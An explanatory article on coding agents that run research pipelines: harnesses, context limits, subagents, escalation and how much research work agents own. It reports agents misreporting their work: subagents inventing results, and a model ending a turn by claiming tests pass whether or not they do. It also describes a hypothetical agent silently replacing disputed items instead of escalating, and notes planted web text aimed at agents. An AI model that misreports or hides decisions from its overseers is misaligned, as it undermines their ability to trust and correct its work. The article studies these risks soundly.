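# Coding agents that run research pipelines: subagents, iteration logs, escalation to people, and the delegation of dataset work

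## How coding assistants came to run experiments

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and acts on the results over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Programmers were the first to use them, for fixing bugs and adding features. Much of machine-learning research is similar work. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes it as changing code, launching experiments, reading the results and choosing the next move. By 2026 researchers were handing all of that to agents, including the choice of the next move, and sometimes related tasks such as making the data for an experiment.

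### The model and the harness

The model inside a coding agent only takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot open a file or start a program by itself. For that it needs a harness, the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, enforces limits and stores its state. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites Anthropic's documentation, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

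A tool, in this sense, is an action the model can request by name, such as reading a file, searching the web or running a command in the terminal (the window where a user types instructions to the computer). The terminal matters most for research. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude can run any command the user could run, which includes starting a training run, checking on it an hour later and plotting the results.

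Harnesses differ enormously in size. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, went through the source code of eleven of them. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python: a loop, a single tool, a list of messages, and caps on cost and steps. The largest run to around a million lines, with permission rules, memory that outlasts a session and ways of starting further agents. The choice can make a real difference. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% under one harness and 12% under another on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Mobile, a programming benchmark. That is about one task against six, so the exact ratio is shaky, but the model was the same both times. (Researchers also use "evaluation harness" for software that runs a finished agent through a set of test tasks. That is a different thing with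 an unluckily similar name.)

### One turn, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens when a user gives Codex an instruction. An example of an instruction, borrowed from Anthropic, is "fix the failing tests". Tests are small programs that check whether the code does what it should.

The harness first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will continue. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and, at the end, the user's request. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call. Here it replies with a call to run the tests. The harness runs them, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The output includes an error that points to a particular file, so the model's next reply is a call to read that file.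 The harness adds the file's contents to the end of the prompt too. The next two replies are calls to make an edit and to run the tests again.

This continues until the model replies with an ordinary message, which ends the turn and lets the user write again. The basic loop doesn't check that message, so if the model writes that the tests now pass, the turn ends whether or not they do. Barbaste and colleagues found that some harness designers have added a check at that point.

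An agent can run an experiment with the same procedure it uses to fix bugs, with a training script in place of the tests and an accuracy figure in place of the error.

### Why a long job outgrows the context window

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. The model can't use anything outside it unless someone wrote it down and the harness loads it again. Bolin measures the window in tokens, the short pieces that make up a model's text, and both the prompt and the reply count towards the maximum.

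Each call to the model sends the full history again, so the prompt keeps growing. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. If each command and its output add 1,000 tokens, which would be modest for a training log, the two-hundredth call sends 200,000 tokens, and the 200 calls send about 20 million in total. Caching reduces the computation needed to process the resent history but doesn't shorten the prompt.

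Models recall details less accurately as the amount of text in their context window grows, even before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this effect "context rot". Anthropic expects it to affect windows of every size for the foreseeable future, so waiting for larger windows is unlikely to solve the problem.

The usual first remedy is compaction, in which the harness has the model summarise the history and then continues from the summary. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks after every tool result whether the text has passed the threshold for compaction. Compaction loses detail. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's summaries keep the user's requests and key pieces of code but may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation. In an experiment, the summary could drop the instruction about which data the agent must leave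 alone. Anthropic therefore advises users to put lasting rules in a file that Claude Code loads at the start of each session.

Agents can also keep their own notes. In a tutorial on running experiments with Codex, NVIDIA gives the agent instructions for keeping a session diary that covers the goal, the decisions so far and the important files. NVIDIA's reason is that Codex may not know how to recover the objective after a long session, a compaction or a dropped connection.

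The agent can also split the job by starting subagents, which are agents that each do one part of the work with their own context window and tools. A subagent might use tens of thousands of tokens, but Anthropic estimates that it often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The orchestrator is the agent or program that divides the work, assigns the parts and collects the results, usually as these summaries. The transcript, the full record of what an agent wrote and did, is a separate and much longer document that Claude Code saves to disk for every session.

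Because so much of a harness's work is of this kind, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness as a context-management system, meant to give the model everything useful for the current step and nothing irrelevant or misleading. What that requires depends on the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early near the limit of its context window, so engineers made the harness reset the context. Such fixes assume that a model cannot do certain things, and the company warns that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

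### From AutoGPT to autoresearch

Early coding assistants suggested code inside an editor, and a person accepted or rejected each suggestion. Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT in March 2023, a few weeks after GPT-4 came out, and with it a person no longer had to act between steps. The user stated a goal, and the program used GPT-4 to break it into sub-tasks and work through them, browsing the web and saving files. It tended to repeat sub-tasks. Its developers thought this happened because it had no memory of having done them, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to the model's finite context window.

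The AI Scientist (2024), from Sakana AI, applied the loop to research. It proposed hypotheses, ran experiments, analysed the results and drafted a paper. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's systems have changed since. The first version relied on code templates that people had prepared for each topic, and it worked through the coding assistant Aider. The second, in 2025, did not use templates and explored a branching tree of experiments instead of a single sequence. Both were special-purpose systems with the stages of a research project built in.

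Claude Code and Codex, which arrived in 2025, had no such stages. They were general agents that could work in any folder of code, with whatever programs the user had installed. OpenAI launched the command-line version of Codex in April of that year. Sakana's newest system still follows a research plan with fixed phases, but a command-line coding agent of this sort now carries out each step.

Karpathy then showed that an agent needed little else. In March 2026 he published *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small set of files for training a language model on one graphics processor. One of the three main files prepares the data and measures the result, and the agent may not change it. Another contains the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third, program.md, holds instructions in plain English and is the only file the researcher is supposed to edit.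 Every run lasts five minutes, so Karpathy expects about twelve experiments an hour and about a hundred in a night. The score is validation bits per byte, roughly the number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not train on, so lower is better. The fixed duration makes models of different sizes comparable on the same machine, but it also makes results from different machines incomparable, as Karpathy acknowledges.

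This is nearly the simplest form of an experiment loop, the repeated cycle of proposing a change, running it, measuring it and keeping or discarding it. In Karpathy's setup, according to *ConflictGuide* (2026), the agent edits the program, starts the training, interprets the output, and then keeps the change or undoes it with Git, a program that stores successive versions of files. It also writes each result into a table. In the experiments in *ConflictGuide*, the agent only proposes edits, but this difference is easy to miss because both setups are called autoresearch.

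Two papers classify autoresearch differently. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) groups it with AI Scientist-v2 as a purpose-built research framework, and argues that such frameworks make it hard to separate the harness's contribution from the agent's. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), which tests research agents on medical tasks, treats it as Codex plus instructions to build a first model, then try one change at a time and keep whatever improves the main score. The second description seems closer to the files themselves, since Karpathy tells users to start Claude, Codex or any other agent and point it at program.md.

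Others soon wrote the instructions out more strictly. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compares Claude Code and Codex on recordings of Quran recitation, and its protocol has the parts that most such loops need:

- An acceptance rule is the stated condition for keeping a change, a result or a data item. Here the agent keeps a change only if the score improves.
- An iteration limit is a cap on attempts, failures, time or money after which the loop must end or hand over. Here it is 30 experiments or one hour, whichever comes first, and the agent also stops after about 15 experiments without improvement.
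- An iteration log is the record of each attempt: what the agent tried, why, what came out and what it decided. Here every experiment gets a row with the time, the code version, the parts of the score and the decision to keep or discard.

The agent also uses the log in its next attempt. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), Claude Code receives the code changes and scores from all earlier attempts, along with the best version so far. Rejected changes are removed from the working files, so each new proposal builds on the best version rather than the latest one.

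When an agent uses a score to choose changes in a loop, that score cannot also serve as an independent final check. Researchers need held-out data, which they keep from the agent during the work and use only for the final measurement. Lange and colleagues provide for a separate final evaluation on data that does not overlap with the data used in the search.

NVIDIA's tutorial goes beyond tuning. The researcher asks Codex to train a model to count coloured stars in pictures and gives the agent five hours. The pictures come from a program that Codex wrote earlier in the same project, so the agent is responsible for both the data and the model trained on it.

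### A test of 1,000 items

In a hypothetical project where the data matter most, a researcher asks a coding agent to build a 1,000-item test of whether a chatbot abandons a correct answer when the user objects. In one item, the user might ask which planet in the solar system has the shortest day, and the chatbot correctly answers Jupiter. The user then writes, "I'm fairly sure it's Saturn", and the test records whether the chatbot keeps its answer.

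The job has six steps:

1. Find sources. The agent looks for facts with settled answers and saves the passage that supports each one.
2. Draft the items. Each needs a question, a correct answer and a plausible but mistaken objection.
3. Check them for wrong answers, ambiguous questions, duplicates and objections that happen to be true.
4. Run a trial on a model. The agent puts the questions to a chatbot, sends the objections and collects the replies.
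5. Revise. If the chatbot gets a question wrong at the outset, for instance, it has no correct answer to abandon, and the item measures nothing.
6. Release the test, with a description of how the agent made it.

Step 3 calls for vetting, which means checking that data mean what their makers say they mean, in addition to checking that files load and code runs. For example, an item with an outdated count of Saturn's moons will load without error but penalise a chatbot for accepting a valid correction.

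Step 4 produces 1,000 conversations, more than the researcher wants to read. She can use a model judge, a language model that scores or approves a model's output, to decide whether each reply gives way. Some replies will be hard to score ("You may be right, though most sources say Jupiter"). She might therefore have people score a hundred of the conversations by hand, and keep those from the agent until she measures how often the judge agrees with the human scores.

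Karpathy's agent could measure its results in bits per byte, but this one has no such number. If it kept whichever items made the chatbot give way most often, it could end up with a collection of confusing questions. Some decisions will need a person, such as what to do when two reputable reference works disagree about the answers to forty items. The agent can escalate, which means passing the decision to a person along with the information needed to make it, here the forty items and the passages from both works. It could instead defer, which means setting the work aside unresolved without asking anyone. It would then move the forty items to another file and write forty replacements, and the researcher would find out only if she read the log.

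## What it means for an agent to own an experiment

An agent that swaps forty disputed items for forty undisputed ones has helped to decide what the test measures, although nobody gave it that decision. People who use coding agents often say that an agent "owns" or "runs" an experiment, which can mean anything from typing the code to choosing the question. It is clearer to go decision by decision. An agent owns a decision if it makes the choice and the work goes ahead without a person having weighed the alternatives. It owns an experiment to the extent that it owns the decisions in it. Seven of them matter in most experiments:

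| Decision | What it settles | In the 1,000-item test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What the experiment should find out | Whether a chatbot abandons a correct answer when the user objects |
| Budget | How much time, money and computing power the work may use | Two days and $500, say |
| Acceptance rule | When to keep a change, a result or a data item | Keep an item if a saved source supports its answer and its objection is false |
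| Next step | What to do after each result | Rewrite the ambiguous items or look for new sources |
| Code | How the plan becomes a working program | The script that sends the objections and stores the replies |
| Reading of the result | What the numbers mean | Whether a high rate of giving way reflects a weak chatbot or confusing items |
| Release | Whether the result leaves the project, and in what form | Whether to publish the test |

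Ownership in this sense comes in degrees. In Karpathy's autoresearch, a person sets the scoring metric, the length of each run and the rule for keeping a change before the agent starts. The agent chooses the next step, writes the code and reads the results, which need little interpretation because a single number is used to judge each change. An agent can therefore run a hundred experiments in a night while owning only two or three of the seven decisions.

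### Direction, tactics and responsibility

Decisions about the question, the budget, the acceptance rule and the release set the direction of the work, while decisions about the next step and the code are tactical. Interpreting a result can be tactical, as in noticing that accuracy rose by two points, but concluding that a whole approach is a dead end changes the direction.

People usually still set the direction of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post on how the company's researchers use agents, reports that people still choose what to work on, which findings deserve more effort, and whether to expand, stop or deploy a system. OpenAI also classified its agents' output using a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI that divides AI development into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal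 fraction of the tokens. This is weaker evidence that people set the direction than it seems, because a decision to drop a project fits in one sentence, while a training script can run to thousands of tokens.

Researchers' own accounts of where their ideas came from are more informative. In November, OpenAI asked its staff about the origins of the core ideas behind two recent models, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) summarises the answers. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers responsible for pretraining credited every core idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited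 people with all the ideas they named for both models. The line between direction and tactics is evidently blurred in places, since a suggested modification is tactical but can determine whether an idea works.

Responsibility is separate from ownership. Whoever is responsible for an experiment has to answer questions about it, correct it and, if necessary, withdraw it. That remains a person's job no matter how many decisions the agent made. If a researcher publishes the 1,000-item test and a reader finds that item 612 has the wrong answer, the researcher has to respond to the reader rather than refer them to the agent.

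The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight projects, mostly in biology. Research groups used agents such as Codex and Claude Code to repair, speed up or rewrite existing programs. The agents did most of the coding, but someone still had to maintain the resulting software. FastQC's developer declined to replace the quality-control program with the new version in the Rust programming language, so the team put the improvements into the original and got the same threefold speedup. STAR, a program that matches fragments of genetic sequence to their place in a genome, had no active maintainer, and its rewrite went to a research consortium.

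### When the person writes only the goal

The definition is harder to apply when the researcher writes only one sentence, such as "Find out whether this chatbot caves in when users push back", and the agent does everything else. The agent has to choose what counts as caving in, even though the researcher seems to have kept the question. Suppose the chatbot reverses its answer in 120 of 1,000 conversations, hedges in 200 and holds firm in the others. It caves in 12% of the time if only reversals count, and 32% if hedges count too.

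Both figures are accurate, but they are answers to different questions, and the agent chose between them. The choice of measure determines what the question means in practice and which number any acceptance rule applies to. So in this case the agent owns the acceptance rule and much of the question, while the researcher owns the topic.

She might approve the measure afterwards. That makes the decision hers only if the agent shows her both counts and explains its choice, so that she can weigh them and pick one. If she reads only that the chatbot caved 12% of the time, she is approving a number without knowing there was a choice.

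People often delegate to each other this way too. A professor who tells a student to "look into" something also leaves the measure unspecified, and most people would then say that the experiment was the student's. Under the definition, an agent given the same kind of instruction also owns its experiment.

A question can also change hands halfway through a project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set an agent the problem of designing a detector for "distribution shift", which means that new data differ from the data a model has dealt with before. When the early detectors failed, the agent argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about the negative result. Each step on the way was tactical: it tried a signal, saw it fail and tried another. By the end, though, the agent was working on a different question from the one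 it had received. (Kirgis and colleagues note that their setup required a paper and gave the agent no way to decline, which may have pushed it in this direction.)

### What the companies measure

Most figures on how much of the research process agents handle come from the companies that sell them. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The two most detailed releases so far are from OpenAI and Anthropic.

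In its September post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By the definition above, such an intern owns tactics. OpenAI's November 2026 report, also titled *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents finish research tasks on their own. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

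Success rates varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

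The figure closest to the 1,000-item test is for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and evaluates models (the tasks, tools and scoring). A Russian news report on OpenAI's findings, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts it at 29%, compared with 72% for answering technical questions. The number is second-hand, and a set of quiz questions is simpler than most training environments. Still, the low rate makes sense, because an agent that builds an evaluation has to work out what should count as success, while an agent that monitors a run mostly reads numbers the run already produces.

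For the figures in its September post, OpenAI used an AI system, which it calls an "agentic classifier", to sort tasks into successes and failures. The length of each task is also estimated, as the time a person would have taken. OpenAI left out tasks for which it could not find a ground-truth outcome, and this could make the reported success rate quite inaccurate. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 remain unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true one could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

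OpenAI also warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Researchers may have learned which tasks agents do well and delegated more of those, or they may have moved on to harder tasks, in which case the figures understate the progress.

An agent's successes can also include tasks where a person helped. In the September post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. The November rates are for agents working alone, so they are the better guide to ownership.

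Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, rates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, where an AI would identify the problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution with no person involved.

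"Leads" is a generous word, because a person still writes the prompt and supervises. Claude can therefore lead a task without owning the question or the release. The index describes how people and AI divide the work, so a high rating doesn't mean the results were right. Anthropic derived the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, and it notes that its own models made them. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. The jump from under 1% to 26% is large enough that some real change is likely, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

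### Two research questions handed over whole

Kirgis and colleagues tested a much larger kind of delegation. They took the central research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was the distribution-shift problem. The papers' own authors wrote out the questions for the agent without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agent's papers as if reviewing for a conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Its advantage is that the agent can't look up the answer and the graders have spent months on the same question.

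Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. It had six days, including a one-day extension. It also had $3,000 of model usage, rented graphics processors and full web access. It could start subagents, keep a research log and check its remaining budget at any time. One subagent acted as a referee and saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form.

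The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults on the rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical obstacle that needed a person was a bug in the harness. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The papers were poor. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personas paper scored 2 and the distribution-shift paper scored 1. The reviewers found the early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first ideas, but objected to the later work, including small hand-picked or synthetic datasets, conclusions that went well beyond the evidence, and writing that was hard to follow.

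Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five causes:

- The agents misjudged how good the work had to be. They dropped promising hypotheses after small tests that could not have settled the matter.
- They responded to criticism without imagination. The AI referee never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents mostly answered by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
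- They did not start again when an approach failed. The distribution-shift agent considered six approaches and had rejected all of them within fourteen hours.
- They managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of the money for model usage, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after another rejection from its own referee.
- They lost track of instructions. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both papers exceeded the page limit.

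The code was fine, but of the seven decisions, the agents failed at choosing the next step and interpreting the results, both of which they owned almost completely. The researchers had also set the acceptance rule, that the paper be worthy of a leading conference, but the agents could not reliably judge how far they were from meeting it.

Kirgis and colleagues reran the distribution-shift question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the harness was the problem. The agent again ran inadequate experiments and contributed nothing new, although it did find a real dataset. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

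Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have influenced how they designed the study and interpreted the logs. None of these concerns accounts for scores this low, but a better model might well score higher. The team plans to repeat the study with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

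The study is compatible with OpenAI's success rates, because OpenAI counted tasks of a few hours with an outcome it could establish, while Kirgis and colleagues set a question that had taken people months. The projects in OpenAI's field report fall between the two. They were often large, but people defined the goals, success criteria and validation methods, and the agents did the implementation. One team used agents to combine fifteen quality-control tools into a single program, which cut the running time on a large dataset from over fifteen hours to under fifteen minutes. The team that rebuilt STAR compared the old and new programs on 10,000 short yeast sequences and got identical results more than 99.8% of the time. These accounts come from people involved in finished projects, so failed attempts may be missing, and the report cautions that the cases are not representative.

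### Four premises for delegation

Someone who wants to hand over an experiment and still answer for the result is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. People can specify what success is.
2. Checking the work costs less than doing it.
3. Mistakes leave a trace that a person can find.
4. The agent stops or asks when it is out of its depth.

Strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For instance, if an automatic test catches every mistake, it matters less whether the agent would have asked for help.

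For some work, success is easy to specify. A faster version of a program should produce the same output as the old one, and an attempt to reproduce a published result should arrive at the published numbers. Agents have become good at reproducing results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing papers from their code and data, and saturated it fifteen months later. But in much research, working out what would count as success is most of the job. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents the conference's own review criteria, and it didn't help enough. The dispute is partly about how much research has success criteria that are hard to specify. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how far AI development depends on open-ended questions rather than steady improvement on a fixed score.

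The claim about the effort of checking has a similar weakness. It holds when the results can be checked against something independent, as they could for STAR. Otherwise, a person has to read the work. According to The Decoder's account of the field report, much of the work moved from writing code to verifying results. At Anthropic, human code review has become the constraint as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The volume of agent work is also growing quickly. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers now each run the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day. At eight hours per workday, each researcher has about 46 hours of agent work to keep up with every day.

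Checking a random sample is faster than checking every item, but it leaves most of the errors in place. If the researcher needs three minutes to compare an item with its source, checking all 1,000 takes 50 hours and checking a random 100 takes five. If 50 of the 1,000 items are wrong, her sample will contain about five of them, which gives her a fair idea of the error rate but leaves about 45 wrong items in the test.

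She could have another agent do the reading. Kirgis and colleagues found that the AI referee raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, but buried the serious ones among minor complaints. They point out that both papers were bad, so the referee may have recognised poor work or may simply have rejected everything.

The traces that agents leave in their code, logs and transcripts are useful only if someone knows to look for them. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented a result. The orchestrator, which had instructions to double-check its subagents, caught all five before they reached the final draft. In the field report, agents rewrote the statistics package bayesm, and in one method the agent set a control parameter to one divided by the intended value. A second bug affected the calculation itself, and tests comparing the program's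 results with existing ones missed it. The researchers found it only by running the method on thousands of artificial datasets with known answers. A wrong answer key in the 1,000-item test would be just as hard to notice, because the total would look ordinary.

The evidence on whether agents stop or ask is mixed. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied were fairly honest about their weaknesses. They gave up attractive claims when experiments contradicted them, and at the original deadline they reported that their own referee still rated the papers as weak rejects. But knowing about these weaknesses did not lead them to rethink the project while there was still time. Philip Ewels, who led the project on quality-control tools, describes agents as "eloquent, convincing, and confidently wrong in ways that are easy to miss", and he never let them judge the accuracy of their own work. OpenAI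 found that people intervened in over half of the successful longer tasks, which supports the premise if the agents asked for help but counts against it if the researchers happened to notice a wrong turn.

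## How one agent directs others

A coding agent given an experiment can act as an orchestrator and start subagents, so the researcher may end up relying on several agents. For the 1,000-item test, the orchestrator might have one subagent look for facts, another write questions and a third check them. The subagents usually get the researcher's instructions only in the orchestrator's wording, and she usually gets their findings only in its summary.

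### What a subagent receives and returns

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes the mechanism in detail. Suppose the orchestrator is Claude, running in the researcher's main session, and it wants a subagent to check fifty astronomy items against their sources. This happens in five steps:

1. The orchestrator picks a type of subagent. Each type has a description of the tasks it suits and a system prompt, which holds the standing instructions for that role. Some types come with Claude Code, and users can define their own in short text files, which can also restrict the tools or name a different model.
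2. The orchestrator writes a task message that explains what it wants.
3. The harness sets up a fresh context window. It puts in the system prompt, the task message, a few details such as the working folder, a snapshot of the project's state in Git, and the lasting rules from the project's instruction files.
4. The subagent works through its own loop of tool calls, usually in the background while the orchestrator carries on.
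5. The subagent's final report goes back to the orchestrator. The pages it read and the commands it ran stay in its own context window.

The subagent doesn't see the conversation between the researcher and the orchestrator, or the files that the orchestrator has already read. If the researcher said that an encyclopedia can't be the only source, the subagent will apply that rule only if the orchestrator repeats it or it is in the instruction files. Two built-in subagent types, Explore and Plan, skip the instruction files to save time and money, so Anthropic advises restating any rule that they must follow.

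A subagent has most of the orchestrator's tools, but not the one for asking the user questions. If it finds two reference works that disagree, it can't ask the user which to trust and can only mention the problem in its report. The user still receives its requests for permission to run a command, labelled with the subagent's name.

The report arrives with a header that labels it as a subagent's output and includes a warning that any instructions or approvals in it carry no authority from the user. The warning is there because the subagent may have read a web page where someone planted text to influence an agent. Claude Code deletes the subagent's transcript after 30 days by default, so a researcher who may need to defend her dataset a year later should keep a copy.

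The orchestrator can also send corrections to a running subagent, or resume a finished one with its history intact. Subagents can start their own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation. By default, the orchestrator can't start another subagent while 20 are running, but there is no cap on the total over a session.

A fork is a subagent that inherits the whole conversation so far, which helps when a task needs too much background to explain in a message. It also inherits any mistaken assumptions in that conversation.

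### Orchestration by a model or by a program

So far the orchestrator has been a model that reads each report and decides what to do next. The alternative is to write the plan as code and have an ordinary program start the subagents. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gave its orchestrators a tool for this. It accepts short scripts in a language similar to JavaScript, with commands to start a subagent, run several in parallel, and pass work through a series of stages. A model still writes the script, but the code determines what happens once it is running.

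For the 1,000-item test, a script could start a checker for each item, save the verdicts in a file, and start a second checker for each item the first one rejected. The script won't lose count or stop early, as a model might, and the verdicts don't all have to pass through a model's context window. The researcher can also read the script before it runs and rerun it after she revises the items.

A script handles only the situations its writer anticipated. If a website starts blocking the checkers halfway through and they report that they can't find the sources, a simple script would reject hundreds of good items in a row. A model reading the reports might notice the pattern and stop.

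Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) argues for using a model as orchestrator in open-ended research, where the steps can't be written out beforehand because each finding changes what is worth looking at next. But some of the company's early orchestrators started 50 subagents for a simple query, and others kept searching for sources that didn't exist. In response, Anthropic added rules of thumb to the prompt, such as using one agent with three to ten tool calls to find a simple fact, and more than ten subagents only for complex research.

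A script is well suited to most of the test, since checking the 1,000th item takes the same steps as checking the first. A model is more useful for deciding what to do about the items that don't fit.

### What subagents are good for, and what they cost

An orchestrator can use subagents to save context, but it loses detail. A subagent that checks fifty items could report that 47 match their sources without mentioning that six of those sources are ten years old. The orchestrator cannot notice the omission because it never saw the sources.

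Longer reports would preserve more, but 1,000 per-item reports of 200 tokens each would put 200,000 tokens back into the orchestrator's window. It is usually better for subagents to save the details in a file and return a short report that gives its location. *IteRate* (Lynch, Liu et al., 2026) describes a similar approach in a system whose agents design software for Wi-Fi devices. The devices produce tens of thousands of records a minute, which go straight into a database. A subagent queries it and returns compact statistics.

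Subagents can also work in parallel. In the best-known early example, Anthropic's 2025 research system, a lead agent split a query into parts, started several subagents to search the web at the same time, and combined what they found. On the company's internal research evaluation, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher, in relative terms, than a single Opus 4 agent. When asked for the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500, the team found the answer by dividing up the work, while the single agent searched slowly, one company after another, and failed.

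Much of this advantage probably came from doing more work in total. Anthropic reported that its agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% figure therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of dividing the work, and it comes from models that are now well over a year old.

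A lead agent wastes tokens when it divides work badly. When the lead agent gave brief instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic found that each subagent needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

Parallel work also causes conflicts when subagents share something. Two of them might open the same file of items, each add fifty, and save, so that the second save erases the fifty items from the first. Claude Code can give each subagent its own copy of the project, known as a worktree, but someone still has to combine the copies. Worktrees also don't stop two subagents from writing the same question about Jupiter, since neither sees the other's items. Experiments can interfere with each other too. The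 agents in *IteRate* are allowed to run only one network test at a time, because two at once would use the same airwaves and distort both measurements.

In 2025, Anthropic thought most coding tasks were less suited to teams of agents than research was, because they had fewer parts that could be done independently. The 1,000-item test involves both kinds of work. Twenty subagents can independently look for facts in twenty subjects, but one agent should write the script that scores the replies.

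### A fresh reader with the same beliefs

The third use of subagents is review. An agent that has spent hours on a dataset has a context window full of its own reasons for thinking the items are good. A new subagent hasn't seen those reasons, so it reads the items more as a stranger would. It may notice an ambiguous question that the first agent missed because its own notes made the intended meaning seem obvious. It may also object to deliberate choices because it doesn't know the reasons for them.

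A fresh context window doesn't change the model, though. In Claude Code, a user-defined subagent runs by default on the same model as the agent that started it. Suppose most of the model's training text gives an old count of Saturn's moons, and the author agent writes an item with that count. The reviewer hasn't seen the author's reasoning, but it learned the same count, so it marks the answer correct. Although its agreement looks independent, it adds almost no evidence that the count is right.

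Review can catch far fewer errors when the reviewer shares the false beliefs that caused them. In an invented example, if 50 of the 1,000 items have a wrong answer and a reviewer misses one error in five at random, ten errors remain after the first review and about two after a second. If 30 of the 50 errors instead come from false beliefs that the reviewer shares, it approves all 30 and misses four of the other 20, so 34 remain. A second reviewer running the same model would only reduce that to about 31.

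Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps little compared with giving the reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on the model's memory, such as the saved source passage, a calculation or the result of running the code. A different model can catch errors that the first one is prone to, but models trained on similar text may share many of their mistakes.

### Separating planning from action

Subagents also let a system's designer limit what each agent can do by giving agents different tools, but these limits can have gaps. The code reviewer in Anthropic's example has no tools for editing or writing files, yet it can still change files by running terminal commands.

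*IteRate* uses such limits to protect real equipment. Its agents try to improve how Wi-Fi devices choose their transmission speed. A higher speed carries more data but fails more often when the signal is weak. The experiments run on 58 devices in a university building, and a wrong setting can take the network down for minutes.

The lead agent, called the Scientist, proposes hypotheses, plans experiments and interprets the results, but it can't change the state of any device. Four subagents do the rest:

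- The Algorithm Designer writes the code but works offline.
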